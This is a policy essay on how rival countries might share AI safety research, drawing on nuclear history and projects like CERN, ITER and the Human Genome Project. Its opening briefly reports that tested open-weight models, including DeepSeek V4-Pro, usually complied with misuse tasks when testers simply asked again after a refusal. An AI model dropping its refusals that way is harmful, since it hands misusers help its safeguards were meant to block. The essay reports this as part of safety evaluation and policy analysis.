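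Later evidence is consistent with the finding that more capable models aren't automatically more resistant to misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind leading American models in capability but far behind in safety. When AISI tested recent open models, safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied when the testers asked again. The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study made small models safer without making them larger. So safety work can produce gains that greater capability would not have brought, but these experiments did not remeasure the correlations for current models.

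### What a rival gains from each kind of research

Bucknall and colleagues ask which safety research countries such as the United States and China could safely do together. They consider four risks: the work could advance capability everywhere, help a rival more than one's own country, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in shared software. They judge verification and common protocols easier to cooperate on than evaluations and shared infrastructure. They don't rank interpretability or alignment training, but the same risks apply to both.

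| Research | Safer to share | Riskier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Verification tools | Ways to confirm facts that both sides agree to disclose | Details of chips and data-centre security |
| Incident reports | Definitions, reporting rules and repaired faults | Attacks that still work |
| Evaluation protocols | Test procedures and tests for false or biased answers | Ways to draw out dangerous capabilities |
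| Interpretability | Ways to detect known faults | Insights into how to train better models |
| Alignment training | Evidence that a method fails | Methods that make models more useful |

Verification tools give a rival little advantage because they confirm claims instead of improving models. For example, nobody can learn how to train a better system from a device that measures how much computing power a training run used. Joint development also helps because countries are more likely to trust a tool they helped to build. The main danger is that one country could hide a flaw in the tool that lets it cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find such flaws. They also warn that inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security while checking something else.

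Cooperating on incident reporting can also be fairly safe, because a common standard mostly records what the parties already know. They first have to agree on what counts as an incident, whom to tell and how much. A full report is more sensitive. If it describes how someone bypassed a model's safeguards, it can help attackers until other developers have fixed the same weakness. The parties could warn affected developers immediately and publish the details later.

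The risk of sharing evaluations depends largely on whether the parties share a procedure or the techniques for carrying it out. Two governments can agree that developers must test for cyber skills before release without revealing their best tests. But to measure the most a model can do, an evaluator needs techniques that bring out its full ability, and these may also improve the model in ordinary use. For example, the simple instruction to "think step by step" improved models' scores, and some developers later built it into their systems. A good test of a dangerous skill can also show a developer whether its models are getting closer to that skill. Cooperation on bias or false answers avoids most of these problems.

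Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is harder to classify as safe or risky to share. A tool that detects deception may give a rival only that ability, which everyone should want it to have. But understanding why a model works can help people design a better one. When Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) developed a new kind of language model in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, they tested designs on a task taken from interpretability research at Anthropic. This modest example doesn't show how often such spillovers occur, but it is a reason to review interpretability findings individually instead of treating the whole field as safe to share.

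Sharing alignment training probably helps a rival the most, as RLHF did. Even a method that only removes deception makes a model more reliable, so its developer can use it for more tasks. The developer might also deploy a system it would otherwise have considered too dangerous, through the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe. But withholding the method is dangerous if the rival will deploy its system anyway, because a misaligned AGI could harm everybody. The case for sharing alignment training is therefore strongest when a rival is close to deployment and will not wait.

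Shared computing infrastructure is riskier than any of this research in one respect, because members can use the machines to run safety experiments or to train more capable models. Bucknall and colleagues note that sharing also partly offsets this risk, since each party can more easily see if another is making rapid progress towards a dangerous capability.

### Would secrecy be safer?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs the benefits of openness against its effect on the race in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He considers openness about source code, scientific findings, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. One person's use of an idea doesn't stop another from using it, so sharing lets more people benefit from existing work.

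Bostrom's main worry is that developers who share their code and science are likely to be close together just before they reach advanced AI. A developer might then be unable to win the race if it uses any safety method that takes extra time or reduces performance. The earlier formula linking lead and safety describes the same danger. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities may have this effect too, but that openness about safety techniques and goals is probably good in the short and long term.

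The conclusion also depends on whose interests count. If openness brings advanced AI sooner, people alive today are more likely to enjoy its benefits, including medical advances that might save their lives. Someone who gives great weight to future generations has less reason to hurry, because a short delay would harm those generations far less than a catastrophe would. Openness also makes it harder for one small group to control the technology, which is a reason to favour it on either view.

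Critics of secrecy reply that it also harms safety, because flaws go unseen. A company's own staff may share blind spots or have reasons to play down a problem. AISI points out that some safety research requires access to a model's weights, and that its researchers use open models for such work. Secrecy can also hide a lack of precautions, and rivals who can't see what a laboratory is doing may assume the worst.

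This reply is a stronger argument for outside scrutiny than for publishing everything. Developers of ordinary open software can repair a flaw once someone finds it, and most users can install the new version. But nobody can repair the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, and those who want to exploit a dangerous flaw will keep the old version. Developers can get much of the benefit of scrutiny by letting independent researchers study a model on secure machines without copying it. Such access has to be wide enough to include critics, since a company that chooses its own inspectors may choose lenient ones.

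Secure access doesn't entirely replace open models. Researchers without connections to a leading company can study an open model without asking permission, and its developer can't withdraw it if their results are embarrassing. For models well behind the frontier, whose capabilities are already widespread, these benefits probably outweigh the little help another release gives rivals. The balance changes for a model that would give many developers a capability only one of them has.

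## What does nuclear history show about sharing a dangerous technology?

The United States built the first atomic bomb and, over four decades, tried several ways of sharing its nuclear knowledge, each with a different effect on the competition. It worked with allies during the war, offered to hand the technology to an international authority, helped other countries with civilian nuclear energy, and later joined the Soviet Union in measuring nuclear explosions.

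### The Manhattan Project as a merger

The Manhattan Project, which advocates of a national AGI programme often take as their model, was also a collaboration between countries. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that Britain was the first to start a concerted bomb programme. Short of resources in wartime, Britain paused its work and joined the American project as a junior partner, sending its experts. Canada supplied uranium and hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal. In the terms of the race models, two teams merged. The merged team tested a bomb in July 1945, less than four years after the American project began.

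The partners did not tell the Soviet Union about the project, although it was their ally against Germany. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviets about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Bohr thought his meeting with Roosevelt had gone well, but Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, yet the public did not learn what it was until the end of the war. Hausenloy and colleagues cite this as evidence that a large organisation can keep a secret. But the Soviet Union was getting information about the project from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came with the British team.

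The Americans also published some of what they knew. In August 1945 they released the Smyth Report, an official account of how they had made the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted it published to justify the cost and make clear what people could safely discuss. He thought it would be of little use to the Soviets, but they translated it and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the American plutonium reactors. Groves had the passage removed from the second edition, but the Soviets spotted the deletion by comparing the two.

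Congress ended the partnership in August 1946 by passing the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act, which stopped officials from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain and Canada. Britain had already restarted its own project after the bombing of Hiroshima, so the cut-off probably made its bomb slower and more expensive to build without changing the decision to build one. Britain tested the bomb in October 1952. Canada lost access too and never tried to build a bomb, so knowledge alone did not determine who joined the competition. The partnership had reduced the number of separate projects only while it lasted. If a joint AGI programme broke up, its members would also leave with much of what they had learned.

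### An owner for the world's uranium

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, proposed a much more ambitious kind of sharing. The committee's leading scientific adviser was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed that inspecting national nuclear plants would not be enough, so it proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own all uranium and other bomb material and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power plants on fuel from the authority. Any uranium mine run by someone else would itself be evidence of cheating, because only the authority could lawfully own one.

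The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no country would be far behind. This would protect members from one another, but a collapse would leave more countries close to a bomb.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch changed it in ways that made it harder for the Soviet Union to accept. The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko answered with his own plan a few days later.

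| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Soviet plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mining and refining** | Owned by the authority | Left largely to private industry | Left to each country |
| **What comes first** | Gradual exchange of information | A survey of Soviet resources | American disarmament |
| **American bombs** | Given up in the last stage | Given up in the last stage | Destroyed within three months |
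| **Cheating** | Visible early, so others can respond | Swift punishment, possibly atomic attack | Penalties under each country's own laws |
| **Security Council veto** | Not a central issue | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The Acheson-Lilienthal report also relied on a technical fix that did not exist. Its advisers hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope, a variant of the same element, so that the fuel would produce power but not an explosion. They admitted that a skilled country might reverse the process. Other scientists soon called the idea impractical, and nobody has made it work. The proposals to let AI projects share helpful capabilities while restricting dangerous ones need a similar separation, and they should not depend on a method that nobody has demonstrated.

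### Could the Soviet Union have agreed?

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would go first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only bargaining power lay in keeping their research and uranium supplies secret, and that they would have to disclose both before the United States gave up anything. The Americans could then have abandoned the plan and kept the information. They could also have kept making bombs for most of the process, as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* pointed out.

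Inspections could also have shown the United States what to bomb, and greater openness might have weakened Stalin's rule. Soviet officials expected the Americans and their allies to dominate any international authority. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Historians disagree about what this refusal proves. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks would have failed even with better policymaking. Stalin had committed to a Soviet bomb in August 1945, before anyone had made him an offer, and four decades later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Any monitoring thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their survival.

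Others emphasize the people involved. Vladislav Zubok, a historian of Soviet foreign policy, has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Shane Maddock argues that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. If he is right, we can infer little from the Soviet refusal about how Moscow would have answered a sincere offer. In any case, by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly to make the other look bad. The evidence about Stalin makes agreement seem very unlikely, but historians have much less material on Soviet decisions than on American ones.

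The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, although one American war plan had assumed that the US monopoly would last until 1956. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. The talks probably did little to speed up the arms race, because both countries had kept working on bombs throughout. Some Americans wanted to enforce the failed plan. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear plants unless Moscow accepted it.

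The closest AI parallel is MAGIC's monopoly. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that such a monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted controls. That is a reasonable reading of 1946, but a single failure doesn't rule out a plan in which both sides make concessions at the same time.

### Atoms for Peace

The next attempt involved sharing more technology with less control. In 1953 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, through which the United States helped other countries with reactors, fuel and training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Suppliers withheld bomb designs, but civilian programmes can provide much of what a country needs to build a bomb.

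The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is producing the explosive material. One kind, plutonium, forms in reactor fuel, and a country can separate it from the used fuel by a chemical process called reprocessing. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, a 2008 dissertation by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, describes how India built a reprocessing plant between 1958 and 1964 with equipment from the United States and Europe and training from the Americans. Suppliers saw little danger because they considered reprocessing a civilian activity. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied.

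In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether India was an exception, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists, raised the likelihood. He concludes that no nuclear assistance is ["proliferation-proof"], because it makes a bomb cheaper to attempt and trains people who could work on one. His claim is about likelihood, so it is consistent with the fact that many countries received help and never wanted a bomb.

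*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) disputed this finding in the same journal. Kroenig's earlier research had found that *sensitive* help, such as building a reprocessing plant or supplying bomb material, made countries more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but that ordinary civilian help did not. Fuhrmann thinks the way Kroenig measured ordinary help may explain the difference. If Kroenig is right, suppliers can safely share a good deal as long as they hold back a few critical technologies.

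Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found no clear evidence that nuclear energy programmes make countries more likely to seek or build a bomb. From 1954 to 2000, countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.20 per cent for other countries. But countries with reactors are also richer and more industrial. Once Miller took this into account, having an energy programme raised the odds by about 40 per cent, which could easily be chance, while industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. Energy programmes did not clearly help countries finish a bomb either. Four of the nine countries that sought one with an energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight that sought one without.

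Weapons programmes are so rare that Miller's tests could have missed a real effect, as he acknowledges. He also counted only power reactors, while Fuhrmann counted agreements, including those for training and research reactors. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Both findings could therefore be true if the spread of nuclear knowledge raises the risk and power stations add little to it. India's bomb fits this account, since its plutonium came from a research reactor.

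Miller also explains how sharing can restrain a recipient. Foreign suppliers and inspectors make a secret weapons programme easier to notice, and a country that relies on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Much of this leverage came from rules that suppliers were slow to adopt. In the 1970s the United States blocked or restricted exports of sensitive technology to five countries, including Pakistan and South Korea. In 1978 it began to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear plants, but the main group of supplier countries adopted the same rule only in 1992, eighteen years after India's nuclear test.

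### Measuring a rival's bombs

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 they still had not ratified it or agreed on how to measure the tests. The Americans wanted to use CORRTEX, which requires access to the test site. Technicians lower a cable into the ground about 30 feet from the bomb's shaft. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and electrical signals show how quickly the cable is getting shorter, which lets scientists calculate the size of the explosion. Soviet officials and many American specialists thought that seismometers were good enough, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists*.

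The governments settled the argument with the Joint Verification Experiment. They exploded one bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September, and teams from both countries measured both explosions with their own equipment. A private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had prepared the way in 1987 by setting off chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to test earthquake instruments. They planned matching explosions in Nevada for April 1988.

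Each side shared facts that it had always kept secret, but neither had to explain how its bombs worked. An American participant told the Los Angeles Times that his team had never before seen Soviet figures for the size of an explosion or Soviet geological data. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library, the White House later claimed that CORRTEX had proved effective without being intrusive. The US government had wanted CORRTEX all along, so its claim was not impartial, but the two sides did agree on how to check the treaty, which came into force in 1990.

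This is the clearest case of sharing that helped to limit the competition, although the treaty only capped the size of tests and left both countries free to keep testing. The experiment was also partly a result of better relations. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes it as a product of the thaw after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Working together did seem to build trust. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that getting to know the American physicists mattered more than the measurements. But the scientists could solve the measurement problem only because both governments already wanted a solution.

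The conditions were much easier than in 1946. Both countries now had large arsenals, so neither was asking the other to stay behind. Inspectors measured one quantity at one agreed place, and the Soviet Union did not have to open its whole nuclear industry. Some AI proposals include similar joint work, such as Hastings-Woodhouse's suggestion that a national AGI project should help develop international standards for verification.

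### Uranium, software and chips

A country that knows how to build a nuclear bomb still needs uranium or plutonium. Both are scarce, which is why the Soviet Union, even with the Smyth Report and Fuchs's information, needed four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb. Inspectors can also weigh these materials and count the plants that process them. By contrast, a thief with enough computers can use a copy of a model's weights at once, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there. Sharing AI models is therefore probably riskier than nuclear history suggests.

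Computer chips are a better match for uranium. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that all AI needs computing power, a physical resource that is easy to detect. An authority could count advanced chips and track where they go. But chips become outdated quickly, while plutonium stays usable in bombs for many decades. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years, each twice as powerful as the last. After six years, a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would do the work of only 12,500 new ones. A country that cheated once would gain less and less from its hidden chips, but inspectors would have to start a new count with every generation.

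Better software has the opposite effect. Suppose that each year it halves the computing power needed for some dangerous capability. A hidden stock of chips with a tenth of the power needed today would be enough within four years, provided the chips still worked. These rates are invented, but they show why old chips could be dangerous even if they mattered little in a race for the frontier. An agreement that only had to keep rivals level could ignore old chips after a few years, but an agreement to prevent anyone from gaining a particular capability would still have to account for them.

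AI is also harder to measure. In 1988 both sides agreed that they should check the size of an explosion, and an underground explosion shakes the ground for thousands of miles. A training run produces no such signal, and the computing power it uses is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Even in joint tests by friendly national AI institutes, graders often disagreed about the results. Rivals would need to do more basic work on measurement before they could run anything like the Joint Verification Experiment.

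Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences, most of which make control of AI harder. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, while companies build most AI and already earn money from it. A country that can survive an attack and strike back gains little from more bombs, but there is no obvious point at which a country would have enough AI. People had also seen what happened to Hiroshima, and there may be no comparable warning about AI.

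A misaligned AGI could harm everybody, which gives rivals who believe in the danger a reason to share safety methods. Truman and Stalin had no such reason to share the bomb, so cooperation may be more likely with AGI.

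## What do large civilian science projects show about speed and rivalry?

Nuclear cooperation began in wartime and served military ends, so it may be a poor guide to how countries build things together in peacetime. Five civilian projects provide some of the missing evidence. The physics laboratory CERN and the satellite network Intelsat have already served as models for AGI proposals. The other three are ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France; the International Space Station, where people have lived since 2000; and the Human Genome Project, which worked out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA.

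The figures in the table come from the projects, their funders and official auditors. They are in the prices of different years and cover different things, so they are better for judging how well each project kept to its plan than for comparing costs across projects. CERN's cost and dates are for its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

| | CERN | ITER | Space station | Human Genome Project | Intelsat |
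|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Motive** | Rebuild European physics | Test fusion power; ease Cold War tension | Share costs; from 1993, tie Russia to the West | Medical and biological knowledge | Cold War prestige; a telephone and television network |
| **Members** | 12 European states at first | EU, US, Russia, China, India, Japan, South Korea | US, Russia, Japan, Canada, 11 European states | Centres in the US, UK, France, Germany, Japan and China | US, Canada, Japan, Australia and European states at first |
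| **Cost** | About 4.3bn Swiss francs in materials | Estimate of €5.9bn in 2001; Europe's part alone now €25.8bn | About $75bn for the US by 2013 | $3bn planned and $2.7bn spent by the US | $200m raised by the American managing company |
| **Planned and actual dates** | Start: 2005; 2008 | Fusion with full fuel: 2035 in the 2016 plan; now 2039 | Completion: 2002; 2011 | Completion: 2005; 2003 | Global coverage: 1967; 1969 |
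| **Results** | Published | Shared among members, and partly with companies | Partners control research in their own share | Public, usually within a day | Free to members |
| **Outside rival** | American laboratories; a Soviet-bloc institute | Private fusion companies | China's own station | Celera, a company | AT&T beforehand; a Soviet-bloc network later |

### CERN

After the Second World War, no country in Western Europe could afford to match American particle accelerators on its own. Twelve governments founded CERN in 1954 to share the expense. Its convention rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results public. Each member state has one vote on the governing council, whatever the state's size, and Chatham House thinks this helps stop any one state from abusing its position.

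These terms were easy to accept because nobody had much to lose. The Higgs boson, which physicists at CERN discovered in 2012, has no military or commercial use. The laboratory's most valuable invention, the World Wide Web, was a by-product, and CERN gave the software away in 1993.

Pooling reduced the number of competing projects inside Europe. Britain closed both its large national accelerators in the late 1970s, while it was helping to pay for a bigger one at CERN, although West Germany kept its own. Competition continued outside Europe, because prestige was enough to sustain it even with almost nothing else at stake. The Soviet Union and its allies founded a similar institute at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956, and American laboratories raced CERN to one discovery after another.

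CERN was slow to build the LHC but finished it. The collider started three years late, in September 2008, and nine days later a faulty electrical connection shut it down for more than a year. The United States had begun building its own collider with little foreign money, designed to be almost three times as powerful. Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion, and the United States later helped pay for the LHC. One comparison proves little, but a budget that rests on a treaty among many governments is probably harder for any one legislature to cancel.

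### ITER

Fusion, the process that powers the sun, releases energy by joining light atoms together. Governments kept their fusion research secret until 1956, when Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, described his results at the British nuclear laboratory at Harwell. Chuyanov writes in *History of Fusion* that the Soviets shared their work because fusion had lost its military interest once they found other ways to get plutonium, and because it was proving so difficult that they needed help.

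The first attempt at a joint fusion reactor, INTOR, never reached the design phase, according to ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva*. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had agreed in 1973 to cooperate on fusion, and scientists began meeting in Vienna a few times a year to plan the machine. ITER replaced it after Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for the widest practicable cooperation on fusion at their Geneva summit in November 1985. According to ITER's *History*, the members approved a final design in 2001, settled on a French site in 2005 and signed the treaty in November 2006, 21 years after the summit. China and South Korea joined in 2003 and India in 2005, so the project came to include nearly every country with a large fusion programme.

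Each ITER member contributes mostly by making parts of the reactor. Europe provides five-elevenths of the total value and the other six members one-eleventh each. The ITER Organization designs the reactor and assembles it. A national or European agency orders the parts from domestic companies, which is politically attractive because the money stays at home. By the end of 2015, Europe's agency had awarded contracts worth about €3.6 billion.

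It also gave the central body little reason to avoid changing the design. The European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) explains that each member had promised to supply its parts whatever they cost. When the ITER Organization changed the design, the member making the part therefore paid most of the added cost. A hypothetical change that saved the organization €1 million in assembly but added €10 million to the price of a European component would look like a saving to the people deciding on it. The design kept changing. This repeatedly affected the reactor building, which Europe had to supply, because a change to any component inside it could mean changing the building too. By December 2015 Europe's agency had run more than €2 billion over its estimates.

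National shares affected management as well. The ITER Organization had seven deputy directors-general, one per member, and made decisions slowly. An outside assessment called its leadership weak and said it "lack[ed] a sense of urgency", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. In 2015 a new director-general cut the deputies to two, and the members set up a central fund to pay for design changes, so that the people ordering a change would feel its cost.

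In-kind contributions explain only part of the delay. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) also attributes the delay to the pandemic, over-optimistic planning, poor quality control and the difficulty of making parts nobody had made before. Some of these problems are hard to separate from the division of labour. South Korea made four of the nine steel sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel and Europe made five, and workers then spent three years repairing the edges where the sections meet. A single manufacturer could have made the same mistakes, though it might have found them sooner.

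Under ITER's current schedule, set in 2024, research is to begin in 2034, followed by fusion with deuterium, a form of hydrogen, in 2035 and full magnetic energy in 2036. In 2039 ITER is to start using deuterium and tritium, the fuel with which it should produce ten times as much heat as it takes in. The more important milestones have slipped by three or four years since the previous plan, from 2016. That plan also included a "first plasma" in 2025, nine years before research is now due to begin, but this was to be a brief test of an incomplete machine. The project had already been delayed before 2016. In 2010 the members had expected to finish construction by 2020.

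ITER's costs have overrun by more than its schedule. In 2001 Europe expected to contribute €2.7 billion. The European Court of Auditors' *European Joint Undertaking for ITER and the Development of Fusion Energy* now puts Europe's contribution at €25.8 billion, though inflation accounts for some of the increase and the two estimates may not cover the same work. The estimated American share rose from $1.1 billion in 2005 to $3.9 billion in 2014, according to the American Institute of Physics.

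ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of schedule and spending less than expected. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports that six of the nine sections of the reactor's core were in place by the end of July 2026, the sixth almost half a year early, and that the last should follow in mid-2027. However, the EU's auditors warned in October of further delays and costs, according to Capital's *Cercetarea UE, sub lupa auditorilor*.

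ITER has also gained rivals during its construction. By February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency listed 66 private fusion projects, 35 of them in the United States, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026). The European auditors name competition from other fusion projects as a threat to ITER's relevance. ITER has responded by helping private companies through a help desk for sharing documents, visits to its experts and the release of some of its software (ITER, 2024). This suits a project meant to prove that fusion works, and it would be harmless even if a company did so first. A joint AGI programme that fell behind would have to think much harder before giving private rivals the same help.

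### The International Space Station

The International Space Station began as a project of the United States and its allies during the Cold War. Reagan announced it in 1984, and Canada, Japan and European countries joined later that decade. By 1993 it was far over budget and NASA had not launched any of it. That June, it survived in the House of Representatives by one vote. The Clinton administration then invited Russia, which had long experience of running space stations but was short of money.

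The United States cooperated partly to limit the spread of missile expertise. Russian rocket engineers, who also knew how to build missiles, had lost their state orders and often went unpaid. In late 1992, Russian authorities stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. NASA later agreed to pay the Russian space agency $400 million for joint flights to Russia's space station, Mir, and for related work. The money kept some of these engineers employed.

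The clearest result for proliferation concerned India. A Russian company had agreed to sell India powerful rocket engines and the technology to make them, and the United States objected that this could help an Indian missile programme. In July 1993 Russia agreed to supply the engines without the technology and to follow international limits on missile exports. The deal included an invitation for Russia to join the space station. India still developed its own engine, but did not fly one successfully until 2014.

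The record on Iran is worse. Russian companies and institutes helped Iran's missile programme in the late 1990s, while Russia was building modules for the station. In 2000 Congress barred NASA from buying station services from Russia unless the president could certify that Russia was preventing such help. Five years later Congress made an exception, because NASA planned to retire the Space Shuttle and would then have no other way to send its astronauts up. The partnership had given each country leverage over the other.

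Nobody knows how many engineers would have sold their skills if the station had not employed them. Evidence from other programmes suggests that paying scientists makes this less likely. Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria, and those who had received Western grants were less willing. The respondents weren't rocket engineers, however, and they might not have acted on their answers.

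Bringing in Russia delayed the station and made it more expensive. The partners moved the planned station to a steeper orbit so that Russian rockets could reach it, which greatly reduced the cargo the Shuttle could carry there. Russia's government did not pay its contractors on time, so the first crew's living quarters arrived more than two years late, in July 2000. NASA's inspector general put total American spending on the station at about $75 billion by 2013, including the Shuttle flights. But having a second, independent way to reach the station proved valuable when the Shuttle was grounded after the *Columbia* accident in 2003, because Russian capsules kept the station occupied.

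China never joined the International Space Station, and in 2011 Congress barred NASA from most bilateral work with China. Chinese astronauts moved into their own station in 2021. China had been planning one since 1992, so exclusion did not start the rival program, although it removed one possible reason to abandon it.

### The Human Genome Project

The United States launched the Human Genome Project in 1990, with a budget of $3 billion and a deadline of 2005. Britain was the other main participant, largely through the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. Laboratories in France, Germany, Japan and eventually China also took part. The participants divided the genome among themselves, so each could work mostly independently.

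In 1991 the US National Institutes of Health, which led the American effort, applied for patents on gene fragments whose function nobody knew. Many scientists feared that laboratories would patent or hoard whatever they sequenced. In February 1996 the leading laboratories and funders met in Bermuda and agreed to put every stretch of sequence longer than about 1,000 letters into a public database, preferably within 24 hours. Biologists usually released such data only when they published a paper, months or years later. The Bermuda rules let any researcher, including the project's competitors, use the sequence immediately, and made it harder for others to patent.

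In May 1998, Craig Venter, a former National Institutes of Health biologist, joined a maker of sequencing machines in announcing a competitor to the public project. They said the new company, which became Celera, would sequence the genome in three years for roughly a tenth of the public budget. Celera planned to sell access to its database and patent some genes. The budget comparison overstated Celera's cost advantage, because the public money also paid for maps, studies of other species and the technology Celera relied on.

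The public project cut the genome into pieces of around 150,000 letters, worked out where each piece belonged, and then broke each one into fragments short enough to sequence. Celera skipped the mapping and broke up the whole genome at once, then read about 27 million fragments and used computers to join them where they overlapped. That is faster, but about half of the human genome is repeated sequences, so a computer can easily join fragments from different places.

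Days after the announcement, the Wellcome Trust sharply increased its funding so that its laboratory could sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. The public project then changed its schedule twice.

| | Rough draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan (1990) | None | 2005 |
| Plan of late 1998 | End of 2001 | 2003 |
| Plan of March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

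The Human Genome Project had planned to complete each region to a high standard before moving on. The important change was to produce a rough draft first, covering most of the genome quickly and correcting the result later. The timing of the new money and deadlines leaves little doubt that rivalry with Celera, a private company, mattered. The public scientists feared that if Celera finished first, it would control the genome and politicians would stop funding the public version. There were other reasons for the change too. Two of the project's leaders, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, had proposed something similar in the mid-1990s, and much faster machines, which Celera's parent company sold to both sides, became available at about this time.

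Attempts to merge the two efforts failed, mainly because the sides disagreed over how long Celera could restrict the use of joint data. In March 2000 Bill Clinton and Tony Blair declared that raw human genome data should be freely available, and Celera's share price fell sharply. Ari Patrinos, an official at the US Department of Energy, then brought the leaders together informally at his house. On 26 June 2000 they appeared together at the White House to announce that both had completed a first survey of the genome. This was a truce between rivals whose work was still unfinished. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute, which ran much of the American work, the public draft had more than 150,000 gaps, and only 28 per cent of the genome met the project's final standard.

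The public project and Celera published separately in February 2001 and kept arguing about quality. In *On the Sequencing of the Human Genome*, Waterston, Eric Lander and Sulston (2002) argued that Celera had not shown that its method worked. Celera had cut the public sequence into short, evenly overlapping pieces and combined them with its own data. A computer could use the overlaps to reassemble the public sequence almost perfectly, they said, so the result was little evidence of what Celera's fragments could achieve alone. Celera's scientists replied that they had broken up the public data to avoid inheriting its mistakes, and that their own fragments had determined most of the structure. They later published a version made only from Celera's data. It covered most of the genome, but other researchers found that it missed many recently duplicated stretches, as critics of the method would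 expect. Both sides were partly right, since later projects widely adopted Celera's approach for other species.

Cooperation and open data did not keep the public project out of a race, though the race did produce a faster draft. Openness even helped its rival, Celera, which could use the public data while the public scientists could not freely use Celera's. The Bermuda rules did achieve their main purpose of keeping the sequence available to everyone. Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera had sequenced first, and protected for a time, with genes that were public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 per cent, so the open rules made the sequence more useful to biology.

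The race also lowered standards, as the race models predict, but only for a while. The public project kept its funding after the White House ceremony and spent almost three more years closing gaps. When it declared the sequence finished in April 2003, fewer than 400 gaps remained. Scientists could publish a poor draft and improve it later because its errors did no terrible harm, but developers may not be able to repair an unsafe AGI afterwards.

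### Intelsat

By 1961 the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would also win friends in poorer countries, so he promised a global satellite system in the same speech in which he proposed the Moon landing. Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other countries. In August 1964 the United States and its partners signed an interim agreement under which Intelsat owned the system and COMSAT managed it.

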